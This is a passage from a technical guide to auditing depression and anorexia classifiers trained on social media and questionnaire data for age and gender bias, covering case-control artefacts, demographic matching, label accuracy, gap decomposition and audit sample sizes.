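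When the table has many age and gender groups, a quick way to summarise it is to train a classifier on age and gender alone and calculate its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, gender alone would give 0.63 with random controls and 0.50 with matched ones. It would give 0.57 for the whole population, so a value somewhat above 0.5 does not prove there is an artefact. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on their own data, using software's estimates of age and gender, and got 0.61. Demographics and label were clearly linked in their dataset, but without a survey-based figure for the same users, an auditor cannot tell how much of the link was real.

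### From the table to the score

A classifier can learn from these counts even without a gender column. Suppose that depressed women and men describe their symptoms alike, and that other features of the text fully reveal the writer's gender. A logistic regression that fits the data well will then give a woman and a man with identical symptoms different scores. Before the model converts their totals to scores between 0 and 1, those totals differ by exactly the log odds ratio of the training data.

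A text might score 0.40 if a man wrote it. If a woman wrote it, a classifier trained on the whole population would score it 0.53, because women really are depressed more often. A classifier trained on disclosed cases and random controls would score it 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag the woman and not the man, but the second adds more than twice the justified amount to every woman's total, so it will flag many women whose texts contain little sign of depression.

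Real proxies reveal gender only partly. For example, 80% of women and 20% of men might write about a certain topic, whether or not they are depressed. A classifier trained on the dataset with random controls would add 0.65 to the total for that topic, compared with 0.32 if it had learned from the whole population. Several such topics together can bring the shift close to the full 1.16. Anyone who writes about the topic gets the increase, including men, while women who never write about it do not. The artefact therefore creates errors within each gender as well as between them. A neural network can pick up the same association because it learns from the same counts, but it has no single weight that an auditor could read off.

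### What matching removes, and what it costs

Matching the controls to the cases by gender brings the log odds ratio to zero. The topic in the last example then occurs equally often among cases and controls, so the classifier gives it no weight. Matching removes the excess that came from disclosure, but it also removes the real difference of 0.54. The woman's text now scores 0.40, the same as the man's, and the classifier no longer flags her.

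Losing the real gender difference in depression rates matters most for borderline texts. If the classifier included that difference, a text that scores 0.95 from a man would score 0.97 from a woman, which changes no decision at most thresholds. The loss matters more when someone has written only a few posts, because the text gives weaker evidence and the base rate should count for more. Matching is still a sensible choice for a study of which words go with depression, because it keeps words that only go with being a woman out of the results. A developer who wants to flag people can match first and then restore the real difference, for example by reweighting to survey rates.

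Matching also hides bias in a dataset, because the log odds ratio will be zero however unevenly people disclosed. The bias is still visible in the cases alone. In the example, 76% of them are women, while the true rates imply 62%. An audit of a matched dataset should therefore compare the share of women among the cases with survey data, as Aguirre and colleagues did when they found that women were overrepresented in their data.

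Cases and controls also need to be matched on age and gender jointly. If the cases are mostly teenage girls and middle-aged men, controls who are mostly teenage boys and middle-aged women could have the same overall mix of ages and genders, but a classifier could still tell the two groups apart by combining age and gender. The CLPsych dataset avoids this because its controls were matched to cases on the combination. Puspo and colleagues call demographic matching rare in social media datasets.

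### When the matching relies on guesses

CLPsych's creators matched controls to cases using ages and genders guessed by software that Aguirre and colleagues call outdated. Errors in these guesses can undo much of the matching. Suppose the software in the worked example gets gender right five times out of six, about the accuracy of the program that Aguirre and colleagues trained, and makes its errors at random. It would count 283 of the 420 cases as women. The researchers would then pick 283 apparent women and 137 apparent men as controls, but only about 259 of these controls would really be women.

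The log odds ratio is zero when calculated from the software's guesses but 0.69 when calculated from people's actual gender, which is still more than the real difference in the population. Matching has removed only about 40% of the original association, and the rest won't show up in a table based on the same guesses. The auditor needs another source of gender information for at least a sample of users, such as a direct question. Aguirre and colleagues used names as a second source for some of the people in CLPsych and found that their depression models performed similarly. This is reassuring about their results but doesn't measure how well the original matching worked.

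Errors in guessing gender that differ between cases and controls can create an association that isn't there. When Yazdavar and colleagues guessed gender from text, the software correctly identified one gender about equally often among depressed users (87%) and controls (86%), but the other only 50% of the time among depressed users and 76% among controls. They do not state which gender is which, but the overall accuracy of 82% implies that the first makes up most of the depressed group, which suggests it is women. If so, the software misclassified half of the depressed men as women. With the same error rates, a dataset with 320 women and 100 men under each label would produce a log odds ratio of 0.37 instead of zero.

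Age estimates had the same problem. The software used text to place users in age bands, and it was correct for 69% of controls aged 35 to 46 but only 33% of depressed users of that age. Among teenagers, it was correct for 14% of controls and 23% of depressed users. A table of depression by estimated age would therefore largely reflect the software's errors.

### Empty cells for older people

On a young platform, some cells of the table will be nearly empty. Suppose 2% of the 200,000 users in the example are 60 or over. At the current US rate of 8.7%, about 350 of those 4,000 people are depressed. If 1% of those 350 disclose their depression, the dataset will contain three or four older cases, or one or two per cell when split by gender. If there were three and a classifier detected them all, its true positive rate for that group could still be as low as 29%.

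Empty cells occur in well-known data. The training portion of CLPsych contains no Hispanic men, according to Aguirre and colleagues. Matching cannot correct for an empty cell because there is nobody in it to match. If a cell has a few cases but no controls, the classifier may treat every sign of that group as a sign of depression.

Researchers often merge cells that contain few people, which hides the gap. Zhang and colleagues' top age band is 40 and over, so it groups a person of 42 with a person of 80. The oldest band that Yazdavar and colleagues used stops at 60. Neither study can support a claim about depression in old age.

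Clinical records could supply older people, but mixing them with social media posts creates a new confound. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) uses records from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, and its largest age group is 48 to 57. If a developer added such records to a collection of tweets by young people, nearly all the older cases would come from clinical records and the younger ones from their own posts. The classifier could then treat the style of a medical record as a sign of age or illness. The hospital's patients also include people with dementia and alcohol dependence, so they don't represent older people with depression in the general population. Unless a developer can find older cases and older controls from the same source, the table's cells for that age group should be left empty and the classifier should be considered untested on it.

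### Choosing people before measuring them

All these problems come from selecting people by the outcome. Medical researchers often choose a group (a cohort) first and then find out who is ill. Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019), in *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, applied this approach to Twitter. They selected users at random, kept those who appeared to live in the United States, and used software to guess each person's age, gender and ethnicity. This gave them a cohort of 48,000 people, none chosen for talking about depression.

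The study clearly improved the sampling but not the measurement. To decide who was depressed, the team used a classifier trained on 327 people from CLPsych who had disclosed a diagnosis, and on matched controls. It flagged 30.2% of the cohort, while the official rate of major depressive episodes among US adults was 6.7%. The cohort's demographic mix differed from the country's, and the team suggests that the classifier may also have picked up milder depression. Still, if the official rate were roughly right for the cohort, at least 78% of the people flagged would be false positives, even if the classifier caught everyone who was ill.

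This weakens the comparison between groups. The classifier flagged women more often than men and younger people more often than older ones, and Amir and colleagues found it encouraging that official statistics show similar patterns. But when most flags are false alarms, a group's predicted rate depends mainly on how many of its healthy members the classifier flags. A classifier that gives higher scores to writing that sounds young or female would produce the same pattern. Matched training data would normally guard against this, but here the matching relied on guesses. The ages in the cohort were also doubtful, because the program that assigned people to five age bands reached an average F1 of only 0.28. The finding that the cohort had very few teenagers is therefore uncertain.

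A cohort would be more useful if its members also answered a questionnaire and gave their age and gender. Identifying cases would then no longer depend on disclosure, although people could still decline to take part. Researchers also need to recruit enough people from the rarest group. If 8.7% of people aged 60 or over are depressed, a study needs about 575 participants of that age to include 50 who are depressed. On a platform where that age group makes up 2% of users, a simple random sample would need nearly 29,000 people. Inviting older users at a higher rate would make the required sample much smaller. Because the researchers set the invitation rate, they can correct for it exactly, which they can't do for the unknown rate of disclosure.

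## Checking whether the labels mean the same thing in each group

Even if a dataset represents each group well, its labels may be more accurate for one group than for another, which can bias a classifier trained on it. Almost every label depends on a judgement that age and gender can influence, whether it is the writer's own answers to a questionnaire, a clinician's diagnosis or an annotator's reading of a post.

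### A question that women and men answer differently

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if a given score reflects the same underlying severity in every group. Invariance fails when equally depressed people answer a question differently because of their age or gender. Researchers call this differential item functioning, and the best-known example is questions about crying.

The CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, includes the statement "I had crying spells". In 2013, *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* pooled several samples and plotted the answers to each item against people's overall level of depression. Crying was the only item on which the curves for women and men differed markedly. At low and slightly above-average levels of depression, both women and men chose "rarely or none of the time". As depression increased, women chose answers indicating more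 frequent crying, while even the most depressed men were most likely to choose "some or a little of the time".

A common model for a yes-or-no question has the same shape as the logistic regression that produces a classifier's score:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(s − b))

Here s is the person's severity, b is the severity at which half of people answer yes, and a controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a is 1.5 for everyone, but b is 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men (invented values). At a severity of 1.0, 68% of women and 32% of men would say they cry. *State of the psychometric methods* (2019) found this kind of shift in three of 51 draft depression items: "crying spells", "felt like crying" and "disliked the way my body looked". Experts on the project advised setting the crying items aside.

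Age can affect responses to the same items. *A longitudinal evaluation of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression scale (CES-D)* (2007) found that, among people with rheumatoid arthritis, those aged 53 or under reported crying and tearfulness more readily than older people with the same level of depression. Women also did so more readily than men.

Each CES-D answer adds 0 to 3 points to a total of up to 60, so a difference of a point or two on crying changes a yes-or-no label only for people near the cut-off. Such a difference matters more when each symptom has its own label, as in BDI-Sen, a dataset of social media sentences labelled for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory. *Can Gender and Age Impact on Response Pattern of Depressive Symptoms* (2019) found that two of that inventory's items, crying and loss of interest in sex, might distort estimates of depression in college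 students. In *The Role of Gender*, Gierschmann (2024) trained classifiers on BDI-Sen and found gender gaps for several symptoms, especially in false positive rates, with most of the gaps favouring men.

Classifiers that predict only an overall label may have a similar problem. If a model gives words about crying the same weight for everyone, it will probably overestimate severity in women who mention crying, or underestimate it in men who do.

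### Whether total scores are comparable

Biased items do not necessarily make the total score misleading. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* (2026) tested a 10-item version of the questionnaire for older people. Women endorsed four items more readily than equally depressed men. The difference was largest for "feel like crying", where women's odds of saying yes were about 2.6 times men's. People aged 75 or over more readily endorsed three items, on memory problems, worthlessness and hopelessness. Yet the AUC for detecting depression was similar for men (0.86) and women (0.82), and for younger (0.84) and older (0.83) participants.

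AUC cannot fully establish the study's conclusion that the scale performs equally well in these groups, because it compares ill and healthy people only within each group. If every woman scored one point higher, the AUC for women would stay the same, but more healthy women would reach a cut-off shared with men. Anyone who uses the scale for yes-or-no labels also needs its error rates at that cut-off, by age and gender.

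The PHQ-9 has no item about crying, and most studies find little bias in it. They typically use a model in which each answer depends on the person's severity:

answer = intercept + loading × severity + error

The loading describes how strongly an item follows severity, and the intercept is the expected answer at a severity of zero. Researchers first check that the items form the same pattern in each group. They then set the loadings equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. If the model still fits about as well, they treat scores as comparable. A common rule allows a drop of 0.01 in the CFI, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1. In *Factor structure of the patient health questionnaire-9 and measurement invariance* (2023), a study of Chinese university students, the CFI fell only from 0.974 to 0.973 when the model used the same loadings and intercepts for women and men.

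Studies in other countries also found invariance across gender and age. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (2019) found it in Peru, and *Are the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 Suitable for Use in India?* (2021) found it in India, although the model fitted poorly at ages 30 to 40. *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* (2024) confirmed it in a representative German sample, but its results for combinations of age and gender were inconclusive, which leaves some doubt about comparing, say, young women with older men.

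The evidence is weaker for old age. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* (2026) again found invariance in Argentina, but 81% of its participants were 18 to 40, and it put everyone over 50 in one age band. The oldest age band in the Indian study ended at 60. Neither study can show whether a score of 10 means the same at 80 as at 55.

The Peruvian study also describes an exception in Dutch research on primary care patients at high risk of depression, where sleep problems had a higher loading for women and loss of interest had a higher one for men. Users of a peer-support forum may resemble those patients more than they resemble the general population.

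Even a successful invariance test can miss two kinds of bias. First, one biased item may hardly change the fit of a nine-item model. Second, if men understate every symptom to the same degree, the model will treat them as less depressed, because it uses only their answers. In *Assessing the dimensionality of the CES-D using multi-dimensional multi-level Rasch models* (2018), women were slightly more likely than men to endorse all items. A separate measure, such as a clinical interview, is needed to tell whether the women were more depressed or more willing to report symptoms.

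### How unequal accuracy creates a gap

A label's sensitivity is its true positive rate, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it marks as healthy. The sum that gave the share of people above the PHQ-9 cut-off works for any label:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 12% of women and 12% of men are depressed. The label has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 for women, and 0.70 and 0.93 for men.

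- Women: 0.85 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88 = 19.0%
- Men: 0.70 × 0.12 + 0.07 × 0.88 = 14.6%

The dataset now shows depression 1.3 times as often in women as in men, although the true rates are equal. Errors in labelling healthy people account for 2.6 points of the 4.4-point gap, and errors in labelling depressed people account for the other 1.8. Healthy people contribute more because there are far more of them. An auditor who checks only whether the label overlooks depressed men would therefore miss the errors among healthy people, which cause most of the gap.

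Testing a classifier against the same labels would not reveal this, because a model that reproduced them perfectly would appear to make no errors while missing 15% of depressed women and 30% of depressed men. Unequal label accuracy can also hide a real difference. If 12% of the women and 19% of the men were depressed, the label would mark about 19% of each group as ill.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

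true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction needs separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each group. Applying the women's figures to the men would give an estimated true rate of 6.1%, about half the correct one. Researchers can get separate figures by interviewing some of the people in the dataset. They would need about 120 depressed people of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.70. At a true rate of 12%, that means interviewing about 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Comparing age groups within each gender would take several times as many interviews.

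### Diagnoses depend on access to care

When the label is a diagnosis, its sensitivity also depends on who sees a professional and what the professional concludes. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews research in which men were less likely than women to seek help and, with identical symptoms, less likely to be diagnosed with depression.

If few healthy people report a diagnosis, the female-to-male ratio in the labels is roughly the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the label's sensitivity in women to its sensitivity in men. In the English survey, the female-to-male ratio was higher for past diagnoses than for conditions detected by the interview, which suggests that ill women were about 13% more likely than ill men to have a diagnosis. This estimate is rough because the diagnoses could date from any time in a person's life, while the interview covered current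 conditions. The same mismatch affects age comparisons. Older people have had more years to receive a diagnosis, so a label based on any past diagnosis overstates their current illness relative to that of younger people.

Diagnosis labels can also make a classifier look better than it is for the group whose depressed members are diagnosed less often. Suppose 85% of depressed women and 70% of depressed men have a diagnosis, and undiagnosed people write less openly about their feelings. A classifier that detects 90% of diagnosed people and 40% of undiagnosed people will detect 82.5% of all depressed women and 75% of all depressed men. It will appear to detect 90% of both if it is tested only on diagnosed people.

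### Who annotates the emotions

The annotators in the study by Smirnov and colleagues misread men's emotions more often than women's. When the majority of five annotators decided the label, the error rate was still 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women, a slightly wider gap than for individual guesses.

Smirnov and colleagues suspect that such labels cause the gender gap in classifiers. But they also found higher error rates for men with dictionary methods, which count words from curated lists and do not learn from labelled posts, so errors in labelling men's posts cannot be the whole explanation. Men's posts may contain fewer clues for both people and software.

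Annotators who resemble the writer identify the writer's emotions slightly more accurately. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. For each post, the team recruited three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. On average, the similar annotators recovered 39% of the writers' own labels (F1 0.30) and the dissimilar annotators recovered 35% (F1 0.28). The team had too little data to separate the effect of age from those of gender and race, and no writer was over 59. Both groups missed most of the emotions writers reported, so matching annotators to writers corrects only a small share of the errors.

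Judgements of distress show a similarly small effect. Aquilina and colleagues collected 9,587 ratings of 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including forums for men, women, mothers, fathers and veterans. Raters who belonged to the relevant group had 1.18 times the odds of agreeing with that community's overall judgement. If outsiders agreed 70% of the time, insiders would agree about 73% of the time. The effect varied between communities and may not come from identity alone, because only insiders knew which forum a post came from. None of the six communities was defined by age.

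Annotators also differ in how many labels they assign. In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset about social dimensions of online comments, men and people under 25 assigned more labels per comment than other annotators. If the same people annotate all groups in the same way, these habits raise every group's apparent rate and don't create a gap between groups. But a gap can appear if younger annotators label posts from a teenage forum and older annotators label the rest. Auditors can check for this if a dataset includes each annotator's individual decisions, age and gender.

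### A study of anorexia on Spanish-language Twitter

*Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it can be to trace a gap to the labels. It reused a dataset from *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* (Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues, 2021). The earlier team searched a year of Spanish tweets for phrases such as "proana" (in favour of anorexia) and "perder peso" (lose weight). Three psychologists and two psychiatrists read samples of each user's tweets, and at least three had to agree on a label. Some controls, called "focused", used anorexia vocabulary without showing signs of the illness. Others came from a random sample of Twitter users. Software assigned each user a gender, with 84% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.

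After removing organisations, Solans Noguero and colleagues had 127 women and 50 men with signs of anorexia, and 157 women and 169 men as controls. Cases made up 45% of the women and 23% of the men. A classifier that learned this association should flag women more readily, and so miss a smaller share of female cases than of male cases. The study's abstract reports the opposite, with a false negative rate of 0.082 for women and 0.005 for men.

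The paper does not identify the model behind these two figures from the abstract, which differ by a factor of 16. The team trained several kinds of model and reports that, for most of those trained on both genders, the false negative rate was about twice as high for women as for men. That twofold gap is a better guide to the typical model. Logistic regression, the team's baseline, had rates of 0.136 and 0.012, a factor of 11, but another table gives its ratio as 4.6. The table may give a lower ratio because it averages the ratios from five rounds of testing instead of dividing the average rates.

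#### What the published error rates measure

The published false negative rates may describe misclassified controls rather than missed cases of anorexia. With 50 ill men, missing one gives a rate of 0.02, so 0.012 and 0.005 look too low. Among the 169 male controls, two errors give 0.012 and one gives 0.006. The F1 scores also suggest this. For men, the baseline's accuracy of 0.948 and false negative rate of 0.012 imply an F1 of about 0.90 if anorexia was the positive class and 0.97 if "control" was. The published F1 is 0.968, and the figures for women and for the other methods also fit "control" as the positive class to within 0.003.

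If that interpretation is right, the baseline wrongly flagged about 14% of healthy women and 1% of healthy men, and missed about 29% of ill women and 19% of ill men. Women would fare worse on both counts, but the relative gap would be much larger for false alarms. Solans Noguero and colleagues describe the published rates as missed cases throughout, so only their code or the individual predictions could show which reading is correct.

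The question also affects how to interpret the team's attempts to reduce the gap. They tried reweighting, a disparate impact remover, which alters the features before training, and calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts the model's output. The last two columns below show the missed cases implied by the published accuracy if "control" was the positive class.

| Method | Published rate, women | Published rate, men | Implied missed cases, women | Implied missed cases, men |
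|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.6% | 1.2% | 29% | 19% |
| Disparate impact remover | 15.4% | 1.7% | 27% | 20% |
| Reweighting | 11.1% | 4.0% | 32% | 16% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 13.6% | 1.2% | 29% | 19% |

Reweighting worked best by the published rates, reducing the team's average ratio from 4.6 to 2.6, partly by more than tripling the men's error rate. But reweighting removes the link between being a woman and being a case, so it should make the model flag fewer women and miss more who are ill. The women's published rate fell, as expected if it measures false alarms. In that case, reweighting widened the gap in missed cases.

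Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap in the published rates, by up to 500% for a neural network whose accuracy was 0.913 for men and 0.844 for women. Models trained on both men's and women's tweets worked better for women than models trained on women's tweets alone. Sikström and colleagues similarly found that younger people's own data was not the best training data for predicting their scores.

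#### Whether the labels or the controls caused the gap

Four of the five clinicians who labelled the tweets were also less accurate on women. Agreement between pairs of clinicians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.807 for women and 0.841 for men. Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that the classifiers preserved or amplified this bias. The evidence is thin because the difference in agreement is small and the team measured each clinician's accuracy against a majority decision that included the clinician's own label.

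The study also gives conflicting accounts of the 119 doubtful cases in the original dataset. According to one passage, the researchers discarded them. According to another, about the comparison of the clinicians, they assigned them to the control group. The final dataset that Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues describe has no doubtful group, so the researchers most likely left these cases out of the classifiers' data but included them in the comparison. A clinician who recognised anorexia in a doubtful case would then count as wrong. If most doubtful cases were women, this alone could make clinicians look less accurate on women.

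Another puzzle is that men's anorexia is usually harder to diagnose in practice, as Solans Noguero and colleagues point out. The search phrases may have matched only posts by men who wrote about the illness in a typical way, and the clinicians may have labelled only those with the clearest signs as cases. Men with less obvious signs would then be missing from the dataset or counted as controls, making both the clinicians and the classifiers seem better at recognising anorexia in men than they are.

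Solans Noguero and colleagues instead think ill and healthy women are harder to tell apart because women write more about diets and food whether or not they are ill. The choice of controls could produce the same pattern. If most of the controls who used anorexia vocabulary were women, the classifier had to separate ill women from healthy women who used similar words, while most healthy men were random users who seldom mentioned the subject.

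Nobody has tested this, but the 2021 paper gives it some support. Women made up a similar share of both control groups, while the random group had fewer organisations and therefore more men. Removing the organisations leaves a higher proportion of women among the focused controls. If the shares that did not differ significantly were equal, women would be about 54% of the remaining focused controls and 42% of the remaining random ones. That difference is probably too small to explain a large gap alone. Reporting false positive rates by gender separately for focused and random controls would test the idea. If the gap nearly disappeared within each group, the mix of controls would explain most of it.

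The study does not report errors by age, although age was the most influential type of feature in the joint model, ahead of vocabulary about eating disorders. People aged 18 or under were also more common among the users with anorexia than in either control group. The model may therefore have raised more false alarms for healthy teenagers than for healthy adults, which could be checked by splitting the same predictions by age.

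## Measuring the gap and splitting it into parts

An auditor who knows how people entered a dataset and how far to trust its labels can then examine the classifier's output. The choice of measure matters because some common measures differ between groups even when the classifier has the same error rates in every group.

### Gaps that come from the base rate alone

Take a classifier that finds 80% of the people with a condition and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, in every group. If b is a group's base rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate, then

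precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

F1 = 2bt / (bt + (1 − b)f + b)

Both formulas contain b. The table shows their values for the base rates in the Spanish anorexia dataset and for US depression rates at two ages.

| Group | Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the anorexia dataset | 45% | 77% | 0.78 |
| Men in the anorexia dataset | 23% | 54% | 0.65 |
| US females aged 12–19 | 26.5% | 59% | 0.68 |
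| US females aged 60 and over | 10.6% | 32% | 0.46 |

F1 is 0.22 lower for the older women than for the teenage girls, although the classifier recognises depression equally well in both groups. Datasets also differ from populations in how common depression is. Aguirre and colleagues kept equal numbers of depressed users and controls, but they put the true rate of depression at about one person in ten. This classifier would have an F1 of 0.80 in a dataset balanced like theirs and 0.44 in a population with that rate.

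Other measures avoid the problem, but most have a weakness of their own.

| Measure | Affected by the base rate? | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | No | Depend on how severe each group's cases are |
| Balanced accuracy | No | Hides a trade between the two kinds of error |
| AUC | No | Ignores where the threshold falls |
| Accuracy | Usually | Can look high when a model flags nobody |
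| Precision, F1, area under the precision-recall curve | Yes | Ignore healthy people whom the model leaves unflagged |
| Predicted rate | Yes | Mixes real differences with errors |

Case severity matters because severe depression is usually easier to detect. If men join a forum only when they are very unwell, a classifier may detect a larger share of the depressed men there than of the depressed women, even if it is no better at detecting equally severe depression in men's posts.

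*Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, which used smartphone data, shows that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison by age. For depression, participants aged 27 or under had a lower F1 than older participants (0.58 against 0.70) but a higher AUC (0.74 against 0.64). Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither difference was statistically significant.

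Equal AUCs do not guarantee equal error rates either. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) used *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing groups, to test a chest X-ray model on patients of different races. The model separated ill from healthy patients about equally well in each group, but a single threshold produced different error rates across groups. For a classifier that flags people, the best starting point is to compare the groups' true and false positive rates at the threshold in use.

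### Splitting a difference in predicted rates

The sum that gave the apparent rate for a label also gives a classifier's predicted rate:

predicted rate = bt + (1 − b)f

The gap between women and men is the difference between two such sums. A general rule divides any difference between two products evenly:

xy − x′y′ = (mean of x and x′) × (y − y′) + (mean of y and y′) × (x − x′)

Applying the rule to bt and to (1 − b)f, then collecting the terms that contain the difference in base rates, gives

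gap = (mean of t − f) × difference in b + (mean b) × difference in t + (1 − mean b) × difference in f

Suppose 16% of women and 10% of men are depressed, roughly the current US rates. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 for women, and 0.70 and 0.12 for men. It flags 29.6% of women and 17.8% of men, a gap of 11.8 percentage points:

- Base rates: 0.59 × 6 = 3.5 points
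- True positive rates: 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 points
- False positive rates: 0.87 × 8 = 7.0 points

Differences in error rates account for 8.3 of the 11.8 points. The difference in false positive rates is smaller than the difference in true positive rates, but it contributes over five times as much because 87% of people are healthy.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed this kind of split in 1955 to compare populations with different age structures, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) prove a version for classifiers that takes its weights from one group at a time. In the example, that version would make the base-rate part 3.48 or 3.60 points, depending on which group's weights are used. Averaging the two gives 3.54 points and avoids having to choose a group.

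The base-rate part is smaller than the real difference of 6 points because the classifier is imperfect, and it would disappear if the classifier were no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues had speech recordings from 44 women, 39% of them depressed, and 63 men, 22% of them depressed. Their model with the original sound features was close to guessing. It flagged about one woman and one man as depressed, so the predicted rates for women and men were almost equal.

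Equal predicted rates can also hide errors that cancel out. Rivas and Frank give an extreme example in which half of each group has the condition. A classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other would still flag 50% of each group.

A real audit of women and men shows why the calculation should include both kinds of error. *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* (2022) found a gap of 26.1 points in predicted rates. True positive rates differed by less than one point, while false positive rates differed by 33.4 points. The share of the gap that came from false positives depends on the base rates. False positives could account for the whole gap if the mean base rate was about 22%, but only 64% of it if the mean was 50%.

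The base rates in the formula should describe the people the classifier will score. In a matched dataset where half of each gender is depressed, the classifier in the worked example would have a gap of 9.0 points, none of it from base rates. An auditor can combine the error rates from such a dataset with base rates from a survey, but only if the depressed and healthy people in the dataset resemble those in the population.

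### How wrong labels distort each part

Counting how many women and men a classifier flags requires no labels, but splitting the gap into parts requires them to estimate the base rate and both error rates. Wrong labels therefore distort every part of the split.

For example, the label with unequal accuracy from the previous section marked 19.0% of women and 14.6% of men as depressed, although the true rate was 12% in both groups. If a classifier copied this label perfectly, the split would attribute the whole 4.4-point gap to base rates, even though label errors caused all of it.

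The split would be misleading even if the classifier had not learned the label's mistakes. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both genders, and its errors are independent of the label's. It flags 27.2% of women and 27.2% of men. Scored against the faulty label, its true positive rate appears to be 0.52 for women and 0.55 for men, because many people whom the label marks as depressed are healthy. The split then gives 1.4 points from base rates and −1.4 points from errors, although the genders do not differ in either.

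Random labelling mistakes also affect measured error, especially in small groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, reversed a random share of the labels in several test sets while leaving the models unchanged. In every dataset, the measured error in the models' probabilities changed more in the smallest group than in the largest. The datasets covered income, employment and online comments, among other subjects, but not mental health.

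A practical check is to repeat the split with several plausible values for label accuracy in each group. If the part of the gap attributed to errors changes sign within that range, the data cannot show which group the classifier treats worse.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a test set contains seven depressed men over 60 and the classifier finds five of them. The true positive rate is 71%, but the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 38% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share p among n people, with z = 1.96, it is

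[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the classifier detects five out of seven depressed older men, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 36% to 92%, so it might miss most depressed older men or hardly any. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), this type of interval has coverage close to the stated 95% with as few as three observations.

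Comparing two groups takes far more people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common measures. For two true positive rates and groups with equal numbers of cases, theirs amounts to

cases per group = 7.85 × [t₁(1 − t₁) + t₂(1 − t₂)] / (t₁ − t₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling 0.80 from 0.70 takes about 290 cases per group by this formula, or 293 by a common variant that pools the two rates. At the base rates in the worked example, a random sample would need about 1,800 women and 2,900 men to contain that many cases in each group. It would need about 3,300 people aged 60 or over, 8.7% of whom are depressed in the US.

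Comparing the false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.12 takes far fewer people. About 330 healthy people per group are enough, so an audit would need to recruit fewer than 400 women and 400 men. Detecting the difference in predicted rates takes only about 200 of each and no labels. A small audit may therefore detect the largest part of the gap in the example but have little chance of detecting a difference in missed cases.

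Many existing datasets are too small to detect any but very large gaps. The DAIC-WOZ interviews include 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, so the true positive rates would have to differ by nearly 40 percentage points for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Larger datasets can still leave small gaps uncertain. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) tested a language-based model on 1,799 entries for women and 1,238 for men, and found true positive rates of 76.0% and 73.8%. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 6,100 cases of each gender.

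A result that is not statistically significant does not establish that a classifier treats two groups alike. Singh and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. When a developer wants to show that a classifier is fair, they suggest reversing the test, so that the developer has to demonstrate that the gap is within the tolerance. A developer with data from too few people will fail the reversed test, which is the right result.

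### Age bands and combined groups

Comparing women with men across all ages can produce a gender gap that does not exist at any age. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of depressed people under 30 and 65% of older ones, whatever their gender. If 70% of the depressed women but only 40% of the depressed men are under 30, the overall true positive rates are 79% and 73%. The six-point difference comes entirely from age. Comparing women and men within each age band, then averaging the differences across bands, removes this gap.

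Wide age bands can hide a gap that exists only at some ages. The auditor needs a base rate for each band, so the survey used for the expected rates is a sensible guide to where the bands should begin and end.

Four age bands and two genders make eight cells. Comparing every pair of cells on both error rates takes 56 tests. At a 5% significance level, about three of these would appear significant even if the classifier had the same error rates in every cell. Comparing each cell with the other seven combined takes 16 tests.

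Sutariya and Petersen correct for the number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method. The auditor sorts the results by p-value, smallest first. With 16 tests, the first p-value must be below 0.05/16, the next below 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, but detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.70 at the strictest threshold would take about 530 cases per group instead of 290.

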